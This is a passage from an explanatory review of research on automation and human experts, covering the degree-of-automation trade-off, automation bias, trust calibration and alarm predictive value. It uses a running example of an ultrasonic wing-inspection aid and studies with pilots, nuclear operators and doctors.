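If inspectors do best with C, next best with B and worst with A, all three pairs agree and τ is 1. If they do best with B, next best with C and worst with A, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ is about .33. A complete reversal gives −1. If they do best with C and equally well with A and B, τ is 2/√(3 × 2), or about .82, after correcting for the tie.

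The group averaged the taus across experiments and tested whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |

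All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. In all but one of the experiments that measured performance both while the aid worked and after it was no longer available, a higher degree of automation had a more favourable relation to performance while the aid worked. The benefit in normal operation is by far the best supported of the four results.

The evidence of harm is weaker. Five of the nine experiments on return-to-manual performance pointed to harm and the other four did not. For situation awareness, five pointed to a loss, four showed no difference and two showed a gain. The group used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. That is defensible because the group had predicted the direction, but two-tailed tests would give *p*-values of about .06 and .10 for these two measures, both above the usual limit of .05.

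Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference gives a tau of 1 or −1, whether people were two seconds slower after the failure or two minutes slower. A difference that misses significance counts as zero, even if the experiment was too small to detect it. An average of −.34 therefore doesn't mean performance fell by 34 per cent, and it can't serve as *L* in the inequality above.

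Another weakness in the evidence for the proposed cause is that only some of the experiments measured situation awareness directly, for instance by stopping the simulation and asking people what was going on. For others, the group inferred a loss of awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice or failing to notice a problem that the aid had not reported. Those mistakes are themselves poor performance when the aid fails, so counting them as lost awareness makes it harder to show that lost awareness *causes* poor performance.

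The pooled results showed no sign of the safe medium level of automation that Kaber and Endsley had hoped for. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some benefit and some added risk, so the group rejected the simple design rule that medium automation is best.

### Does harm jump when an aid starts choosing?

The best-known claim from the meta-analysis is that the danger rises sharply when automation crosses from analysing information to choosing an action. The group picked out six experiments with conditions on both sides of that boundary and reported an average tau of +.68 for performance while the aid worked and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern.

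The −.90 comes from only two of the six experiments: Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), with a tau of −1, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), with −.82. The same three people carried out both, with students as participants. The other four experiments contribute to the +.68 but have no return-to-manual data, which would show what happens after the aid is gone.

Without these two, the other seven of the nine experiments average about −.17. The harm looks much weaker where no condition crossed the boundary, which could support the boundary but could just as well reflect the task those two experiments used or how the team measured failure. One of the seven, by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, had a tau of −.84 without crossing the boundary as the group defined it. The jump is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but not an established threshold that a designer can rely on.

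The 2011 experiment also fits poorly with the proposed cause. Tau was at its lowest possible value for return-to-manual performance but was zero for situation awareness. Either the measure of awareness missed the aspects that affected performance, or the students did worse for another reason, such as lack of practice during the session.

### Pilots in icing conditions

Some evidence from experts suggests that the boundary matters, though it concerns a different kind of failure. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder reported an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches and encountered icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a *status display* that told them about the ice, and nine had a *command display* that told them how to respond. In terms of stages, the status display analysed information and the command display chose an action.

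Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the better choice unless the aid can be trusted to be right every time.

This might happen because a command lets the user act without checking the evidence. A pilot who reads a wrong report about ice can still compare it with how the aircraft is handling before she decides what to do. If she receives a wrong command under time pressure, she may simply carry it out. Automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence, would make this worse. For the wing cover, the corresponding choice is between an aid that displays "weak echo, 70 square millimetres"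 and one that displays "reject".

The meta-analysis defined return-to-manual performance as performance after a complete breakdown, but the pilots' aid remained available and gave wrong advice, which they either followed or didn't. This experiment therefore added a tau of 1 for performance with a working aid and no data on performance after a failure. As a result, the experiment most often used to illustrate the lumberjack effect in experts did not contribute to the −.34 or the −.90. It is also small, with nine pilots in each group, though the participants were professionals and the flying was realistic.

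### How much of the evidence comes from experts?

Very little of the evidence comes from experts. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and one of the remaining four used military personnel who were new to the task. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) examined those four. It was written by Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology.

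The meta-analysis counted three experiments as using experts. One was Sarter and Schroeder's. In another, by Cummings and Mitchell, military personnel controlled several unmanned aircraft in an imagined future system, so their expertise only partly matched the task. The degree of automation was not related to performance or situation awareness, but each condition had only three people. In the third, Metzger and Parasuraman tested air traffic controllers with an aid for predicting conflicts between aircraft. It is the only one of the three with return-to-manual data, and its tau is zero on every measure.

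Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect might help engineers predict what happens in simple work that students can learn in a few hours, but that there was little reason to extend it to complex work. They also thought that leaving out these few experiments would probably make the effect look stronger. Their reading of the balance of the evidence seems right, but a tau of zero is weak evidence that an effect is absent. For example, Metzger and Parasuraman's 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .14), so the ranking method gave a tau of zero.

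### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reanalysed a 2002 experiment in which eight crews of licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a nuclear plant. Each crew worked with four versions of a procedure, one manual and three with increasing support from a computerised aid that guided operators through the steps.

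The crews first spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing a series of valves. One relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to notice this and close a second valve, called a block valve, to stop the leak. Another disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical fault, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events made the faulty valve a problem again, and crews who had not dealt with it faced a loss of coolant and a rapid fall in temperature.

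According to the lumberjack effect, crews with more automated procedures should have known less about the plant and handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. This trend accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in awareness scores, a large effect.

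The operators had a different impression. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that crews rated their out-of-the-loop problems as greater at higher degrees of automation. The degree of automation also affected how well they felt they cooperated with the aid. Both effects were statistically significant.

The slides also cover an earlier experiment with automated procedures at a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. A higher degree of automation made routine work more efficient and showed no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. However, most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the aid. Judging from the statistics, there were only about six participants, far too few to rule out a harmful effect.

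In a third study, from 2009, automation ran a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when crews had lost track of what the plant was doing. They found 17 probable cases, had process experts examine each one, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory and did not set out to compare degrees of automation, so it can't show whether less automation would have been better or worse.

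### Five objections to the nuclear study

Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020, objecting mainly that the failure in the simulator was in the plant rather than in the aid. A valve failed, while the aid kept working as its designers intended. The lumberjack effect is a prediction about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. An aid that helps people manage faults might well help them more at a higher degree of automation, so finding no harm in that case doesn't contradict the prediction.

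In aircraft inspection, for example, a delamination in the wing cover is a fault that the aid is meant to find in the part. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the aid itself to fail, by missing the delamination or crashing, while an inspector was relying on it.

This objection is strong, but the distinction it draws is less clear than it sounds. When the valve stuck, the conditions for the next step of the procedure no longer held, so the automation could not proceed. From the crew's point of view, the support had stopped partway through. Also, if automation dulls people's awareness of the plant, they should be slow to notice a stuck valve. The result is therefore some evidence against the proposed cause, even if it doesn't test the whole prediction.

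Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and they scored well if their ratings matched the judgements of process experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is currently open or closed, which is what she needs to know when something goes wrong. The measure may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. It seems unwise to treat the rise in scores as proof that automation improved awareness, although it does show that crews still knew which readings were relevant.

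They also object that Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the operators' own ratings, which did fit the lumberjack effect. With eight crews, they argue, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference in failure performance. It also didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare that with how the crews performed during failures.

That last objection matters less for the stronger reading of the effect, that crews with more automation do worse after a failure than crews with less. Researchers can test this without knowing how the crews perform in routine operation. But they need the routine figures to tell whether performance dropped more with more automation, or whether the automation brought any benefit to weigh against the risk.

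Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. To address the complaint about size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The differences in response time and task performance were still far from significant (*p* = .78 and .70). They put the statistical power of the new analysis at .94, meaning a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. They thought the ratings might simply reflect operators' dislike of an unfamiliar system, and noted that the lumberjack effect makes no prediction about feelings.

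The larger data set addresses the concern about too few crews fairly well. It cannot address the concern about the valve, because the observations are of a plant fault rather than a failed aid. The study gives good reason to doubt that more automation always makes experts worse at handling plant faults, but it does not show how they would cope if the procedure aid directed them to the wrong step.

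### What counts as a failure of the aid?

The argument about the valve depended partly on how automation failure is defined. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined it either too narrowly or too broadly, and that this has caused confusion about which failures fairly test a prediction. They support their argument with three aviation events and divide the failures that automation causes into three main classes.

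An *elementary* failure is the breakdown of a single component or function, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Laboratory studies mostly use this kind. A *systemic* failure arises from the systems around the automation, for example when a faulty sensor gives it a false reading and it responds as designed. An *interaction breakdown* comes from a poor fit between the automation and the people using it, such as a mode that the display doesn't show.

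All three kinds of failure can happen to the ultrasonic aid. A crash that wipes out the marks is an elementary failure. When the autoencoder missed a defect because two passes of the probe did not overlap enough, the model worked as designed, but on incomplete data, which is closer to a systemic failure. If the software removes the back-wall echo without the inspector knowing, she may wrongly believe that it has checked for porosity, which is an interaction breakdown. In every case the inspector misses a defect, but the clues differ. A crash is obvious, whereas a gap in the scan looks like sound material unless she checks where the probe went.

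The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary way of sorting failures, based on the division of human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. They point out that operators care about functions, so if the support disappears or malfunctions, operators consider the automation to have failed, whichever component caused the problem. This at least partly supports Jamieson and Skraaning's position on the valve.

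Other papers shift the focus away from the degree of automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, because accidents also happen when the automation "performs as designed". Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places failures within a larger system of multiple people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, questions how useful the concept of automation failure remains as the system's boundaries widen, and sees benefits in allowing more than one definition.

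A wide view of automation failure makes sense when investigating an accident, where many things have usually gone wrong. It is less helpful for testing the lumberjack effect. If every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, no experiment could show that the automation worked but the person still performed badly. Classifying failures also cannot show whether people respond differently to different kinds of failure. To test that, researchers would have to vary the kind of failure and the degree of automation in the same experiment.

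### Missed conflicts in simulated air traffic control

A more recent experiment avoids the problem with the valve because the aid itself failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 undergraduates monitor a simulated sector of airspace and prevent *conflicts*, in which two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow.

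Half of the students used an aid with a lower degree of automation. It highlighted every pair of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided which pairs to separate. The other half used an aid that resolved conflicts itself by sending one of the two aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The three half-hour sessions included 30 conflicts in total. Both aids handled 24 correctly and missed the same six, which the students had to spot and resolve unaided.

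Students with the more automated aid took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, a small to moderate effect (*d* = .46). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, so there is no clear evidence that the higher degree of automation made people fail more often. Whether the delay matters depends on how early the conflict becomes visible and how much time remains to turn an aircraft away.

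The result fits the stronger reading of the lumberjack effect, and the two aids lie on opposite sides of the boundary between analysing and acting. With 102 people in each group, it is more solid evidence than the two experiments behind the −.90. But it can't show that the boundary itself matters, because the aid that resolved conflicts also did more overall. Testing that would also require aids that differ by a similar amount but lie on the same side of the boundary.

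The study also does not show why students with the more automated aid were slower. Loss of situation awareness would explain the delay, but Griffiths and colleagues did not measure it. Trust would also explain the delay, since it was much higher among these students. Practice is another possible explanation, because students with the simpler aid had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout. However, students with the simpler aid raised more false alarms, intervening when two aircraft would have passed safely.

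The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. Whichever aid they had, they were less likely to catch a conflict it missed after their workload had risen above their own average. Each extra point of workload cut the odds of resolving the conflict by a factor of 1.75, and each extra point of fatigue cut them by a factor of 1.4. A rise in a student's trust went with better odds. The trust finding is tentative, because an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down, and the new one did not repeat that result.

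The link with workload complicates the usual advice to keep people busy with the task. Students with the simpler aid tended to report a higher workload, though the difference was not significant (*p* = .08). If a lower degree of automation keeps people alert but also increases their workload, the conflicts they miss could offset some of the speed they gain after a failure.

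## Why do experts follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Experts seem to follow wrong advice mainly because checking it takes effort, and an aid that is usually right gives them little reason to check. They tend to reject right advice when the aid has raised many false alarms, when they have seen it make a mistake, or when it contradicts what they already think. The same person can make both errors in one session with the same aid. Experienced people seem to follow wrong advice less, but they still follow a lot of it.

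Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called relying on automation too much *misuse* and neglecting or underusing it *disuse*. For a single output, misuse means accepting it when it is wrong, and disuse means rejecting it when it is right. These errors are easy to count, but the count partly reflects luck. An inspector who approves the ultrasonic aid's marks without looking takes the same risk each time, but by this definition she misuses the aid only when a mark is false. Parasuraman and Riley also described *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for how people will then perform. They thought abuse could encourage both misuse and disuse.

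Misuse leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, the expert acts on wrong advice, for example by rejecting a sound wing cover because the aid marked a harmless echo. In an *error of omission*, she fails to act because the aid gave no warning, for example by passing a cover that has a delamination in an unmarked area. *Complacency* is a habit of checking the aid too little. It causes no error until the aid fails, which can take years.

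### What users learn from an aid's record

A single aid can encourage both misuse and disuse. Suppose the ultrasonic aid searches 1,000 areas of a wing cover, 10 of which contain defects. It marks 9 of the 10, along with about 50 (5 per cent) of the 990 sound areas. The inspector receives 59 marks, of which only 9 (15 per cent) are correct. Only one of the 941 unmarked areas contains a defect, so 99.9 per cent of them are sound.

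After a few months with this aid, she could reasonably conclude that most marks waste her time and that unmarked areas are safe to skip. If she starts dismissing marks at a glance, she will sometimes dismiss one that shows a real defect, which is called disuse. If she stops reading the unmarked areas, she will miss the tenth defect, which is an error of omission.

Parasuraman and Riley blamed false alarms for much of the disuse they found. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the problem is. When the problem is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

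### How a good record leads to an unseen failure

Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both by how people divide their attention. For the inspector, the process would go roughly like this:

1. She starts by comparing the aid's output with the scans, and the aid keeps being right.
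2. Other work is waiting, so she spends less time on the scans. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention.
3. Nothing goes wrong, which seems to confirm that she didn't need to check. She checks even less, and knows less about each part.
4. The aid misses a delamination. Her screen looks as it does for a sound part, so she passes it.

Even this error will look to her like another success unless someone later finds the flaw. If that happens, her trust may fall sharply and she may start rejecting good advice.

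Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts become complacent and that practice alone doesn't overcome this complacency. They also concluded that training and instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias. Their account fits the air traffic control experiment, in which students missed more conflicts when their workload rose.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone who watches several things has to leave each unwatched at times, and even an ideal observer would rarely look at the one that almost never fails. To call an observer complacent, a researcher has to show that she checked less often than the risk justified. If reading an unmarked area of the wing cover takes a minute, the inspector would spend nearly 16 hours reading 941 areas to find one defect. That may be worth the time for an airliner, but not in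 many other jobs.

Experiments also differ in when the aid first fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after a long run of correct advice, and compared wrong advice with missing advice. People who have just caught an error probably become more careful, so results from an experiment with many errors may be a poor guide to how someone behaves when their aid hasn't failed in months.

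### Did the expert look?

An expert may give the same wrong answer as the aid for several reasons. She may never have looked at the evidence, she may have looked and then deferred to the aid, or she might have made the same mistake without it. To tell these apart, a study has to record what she answers before seeing the advice, which evidence she opens and for how long, and her final answer.

| What the inspector did | What the record would contain |
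|---|---|
| Did not look | She never opened the side views of that area |
| Looked but did not recognise the flaw | She opened them, and her first answer was already wrong |
| Recognised the flaw, then deferred | She reported it at first and withdrew it after seeing the aid's output |

The remedies differ too. More time might help an inspector who didn't look, while one who doesn't recognise the flaw needs training in reading scans. An inspector who defers needs a better idea of when the aid is wrong.

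AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study of radiologists reading breast X-rays with an AI aid. When the aid missed a cancer, the typical reader's hit rate fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. This suggests that they erred partly because they didn't look carefully enough, though a reader who had already decided to defer to the aid would also look away sooner.

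Checking the data doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. In experiments with students on a simulated life-support system, Manzey and colleagues logged which readings each student called up. Some followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had called up the readings that contradicted it.

### Pilots with a bad route and a false fire warning

Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to think aloud while replanning flights around bad weather. With one version of the software, pilots sketched routes themselves. A second version also searched for routes within limits the pilot had set, and the most automated version proposed a route without being asked. In one scenario the proposed route was poor because the software did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received the proposal explored fewer alternatives and were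 more likely to accept a poor route. The think-aloud record is stronger evidence than a count of wrong answers because it shows that the proposal changed what the pilots considered.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues (1998) studied 25 airline pilots in a simulator whose automated systems occasionally failed, for example by not making an altitude change the pilot had entered. Pilots missed about half of these failures. They also shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though the engine's other instruments showed normal readings.

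The shutdown is less clear evidence of bias than it may seem. Even a pilot who doubted the warning could have had good reason to shut down the engine, because ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board, while an airliner can usually fly safely with one engine off. But some pilots later remembered signs of fire that were never there, which suggests that the warning also changed what they believed. Because of such false memories, researchers can't rely on later interviews to find out whether someone looked for signs of fire.

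Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Does experience protect?

The best-known single study to compare novices and experts comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The category suggested to them was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

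| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at all three experience levels did almost equally well, so a test using only those cases would show almost no benefit from experience.

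The figures also show disuse. Each group miscategorized about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion, so it must have rejected those suggestions.

Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not also read the mammograms without the aid. We don't know, then, how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone, or how far the suggestions caused the errors. Moderately experienced readers may also have resisted the wrong suggestions better than novices because they knew mammograms better, without being more sceptical of the aid. Choosing a neighbouring category does not always change what happens to the patient.

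The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the study measured how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI. An error rate of 30 per cent is also high for an aid in use. The study could understate or overstate how much radiologists defer in practice. They might defer even more to an aid that rarely fails, since frequent errors may have made them suspicious in the study. But they might also check more carefully when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

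The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study that measured the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals with and without advice. Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it, while correct advice made them much more accurate. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to verify.

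Results might vary so much partly because some advice is harder to check. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automatic diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent. The clinicians evidently caught most of the errors, whereas even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of theirs. A heart tracing may be easier to check than a mammogram grade, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

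Medical training doesn't always help people notice when an aid is wrong. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which doctors failed to notice from patients' results that a treatment was completely ineffective. They also seemed no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people in an earlier study by the same researchers. This comparison is across two studies, so it is weaker evidence than Dratsch's.

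### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces fluent text whether or not its answer is right. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described their plan for a randomised trial of how such a model affects doctors. They published the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

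Doctors given error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was also correct more often, in 90.5 per cent of cases compared with 76.1 per cent. The reasoning scores are averaged over all six cases, so if the whole difference came from the three with planted errors, it was about 28 points on those cases.

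Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, the trial shows that flawed advice did harm compared with good advice. It doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, since every doctor had access to recommendations. It also doesn't show how often doctors recognised the right diagnosis and then dropped it. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed group may never have seen an error.

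The timing of advice also affects whether experts follow it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which doctors were more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The researchers had expected this of lay people, but were surprised to see it so clearly in experienced clinicians.

### Studies that found no bias

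Some studies find that experts defer to decision aids, and others do not. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found both results even among studies in which the aid suggested one option and the expert accepted or refused it. Those studies all used level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, so the level of automation cannot explain the disagreement. Overloaded users sometimes follow the aid to save effort and sometimes stop using it because it complicates the task. Ziadeh and Knoche say that nobody yet knows why users respond differently.

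*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in routine care. Notes by doctors with and without PreA's help did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans, and a classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart.

This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's text wholesale. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant errors as Qazi and colleagues did. If PreA's output mostly matched what doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike whether or not the doctors had checked the output.

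### Why experts reject right advice

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person, often themselves. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. People seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made mistakes of the same size.

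Most of these participants were students or online workers, so the finding may not apply to experts. By contrast, the later paper *Algorithm Appreciation* (Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible because most of these lay people had not seen the algorithm fail. People may start out trusting an algorithm and then lose much of that trust when it makes an error. But the professional forecasters in the same study discounted the advice, whatever its source, and were less accurate as a result.

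*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured misuse and disuse in the same experts. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer, with links to its sources. The physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent after seeing the model's answers.

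In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the aid was right. Physicians switched to the aid's answer in 110 of these (64.3 per cent) and rejected it in 61. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the aid was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent) and gave it up in 17. They judged the advice well at almost the same rate in both cases, but lost far more correct answers by rejecting right advice (disuse) than by following wrong advice (misuse), because the aid was usually right.

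The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without the aid, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try. Answering alone first probably also made physicians less likely to defer to the aid. If they had seen its answer from the start, they might have rejected right advice less often and followed wrong advice more often.

Disuse may also explain the results of a trial with 50 doctors, which Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, which was not a significant difference. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have rejected good answers, but they may also have asked the model less useful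 questions than the researchers did.

### Matching trust to the aid

John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) relates both errors to trust, which it defines as the attitude that an aid will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. *Trust calibration* is the match between that trust and what the aid can do. Too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse. An expert's trust should also change with the aid's ability (*resolution*) and attach to particular functions and situations (*specificity*). An inspector with specific trust would rely on the ultrasonic aid in the middle of a panel but not close to the back wall, where it misses defects.

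The obvious way to calibrate trust is to tell people how accurate the aid is. But a single figure leaves out the specificity. Suppose an inspector must call each area sound or defective, and that she is right 80 per cent of the time and the aid 90 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 26 areas in every 100:

- aid right, inspector wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent;
- aid wrong, inspector right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent.

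When the expert and the aid disagree, the aid is therefore right in 18 cases out of 26, or 69 per cent. If she knows nothing else about the case, her best policy is to accept the aid's answer every time, including in the 8 cases where she was right and the aid was wrong. Her trust then matches the aid's average accuracy, but she still makes every possible error of misuse. To do better, she has to know which of the aid's answers to doubt.

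She may also ignore the figure, and sometimes she should, because a figure measured on plastic inserts may not hold for natural porosity. Her own experience with the aid will probably convince her more than a number in a manual. The figure also doesn't make checking any quicker.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had much the same design as the trial by Qazi and colleagues, with 72 doctors trained in AI, six cases and planted errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

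These doctors received everything together, so the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped at all. The arithmetic above suggests that most of the benefit came from the case-by-case ratings, because doctors could use only those ratings to identify which three recommendations to doubt.

A signal about each case can help experts judge advice, but it can also mislead them. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the sources the aid cited supported its answer. When most of the physicians rating a question found support, the aid was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the right answer in 76.9 per cent of decisions when they saw support and 34 per cent when they didn't. But when the aid was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if a source seemed to support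 the aid, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

These physicians had looked at the evidence before they deferred, so telling them to check would not have been enough. The numbers are small, and because the comparison was not randomised, physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change their minds.

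## When do an expert and an aid together beat either alone?

An expert and an aid together beat either alone when each has evidence the other lacks and the expert gives the aid's output roughly the weight it deserves. Experiments suggest that pairs rarely achieve this result. On average, people do better with an aid than without one, but the pair does worse than the better of its two members alone. An aid can therefore improve an expert's judgement (augmentation) without the pair outperforming both the expert and the aid (*complementarity*). Many studies can detect only augmentation because they never test the aid by itself.

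### What an alarm is worth when flaws are rare

Suppose the scan of a wing cover has 10,000 segments, and 100 of them contain a flaw. The ultrasonic aid marks 95 per cent of the flawed segments and leaves 95 per cent of the sound ones unmarked. Physicians call the first figure sensitivity and the second specificity.

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Unmarked | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
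| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 marks, or 16 per cent, show a real flaw. This share is the aid's *positive predictive value*. Its *negative predictive value*, the share of unmarked segments that are sound, is 99.95 per cent.

The aid is still useful, because a mark raises the chance of a flaw from 1 per cent to 16, and an inspector who opened only the marked segments could find 95 of the 100 flaws in 6 per cent of the data. But as with the aid that searched 1,000 areas, she would soon learn from the false alarms to dismiss marks at a glance. There is about one chance in six that the first ten marks she opens are all false, and if she dismissed every mark without examining it, she would still be right about five times out of six.

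Raising the hit rate would hardly increase the share of marks that are real flaws. If the aid marked all 100 flaws and raised as many false alarms as before, 17 per cent of its marks would be real. If its hit rate stayed the same but it raised false alarms on 1 per cent of the sound segments instead of 5, about half of its 194 marks would be real.

The rarity of flaws also makes laboratory results hard to transfer. Schuler (2024) points out in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that hazards are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more common. If half the segments were flawed, 95 per cent of the same aid's marks would be correct. Students in such an experiment would learn to trust the aid, whereas inspectors, who rarely encounter flaws, would learn to ignore it.

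### Heeding alarms and trusting silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes *compliance*, which means acting when a warning system raises an alarm, from *reliance*, which means not acting when it is silent. An inspector who based both on the aid's record would be wary of its marks but trust it almost completely when it marks nothing. A single rating of her trust in the aid would combine these two opposite attitudes.

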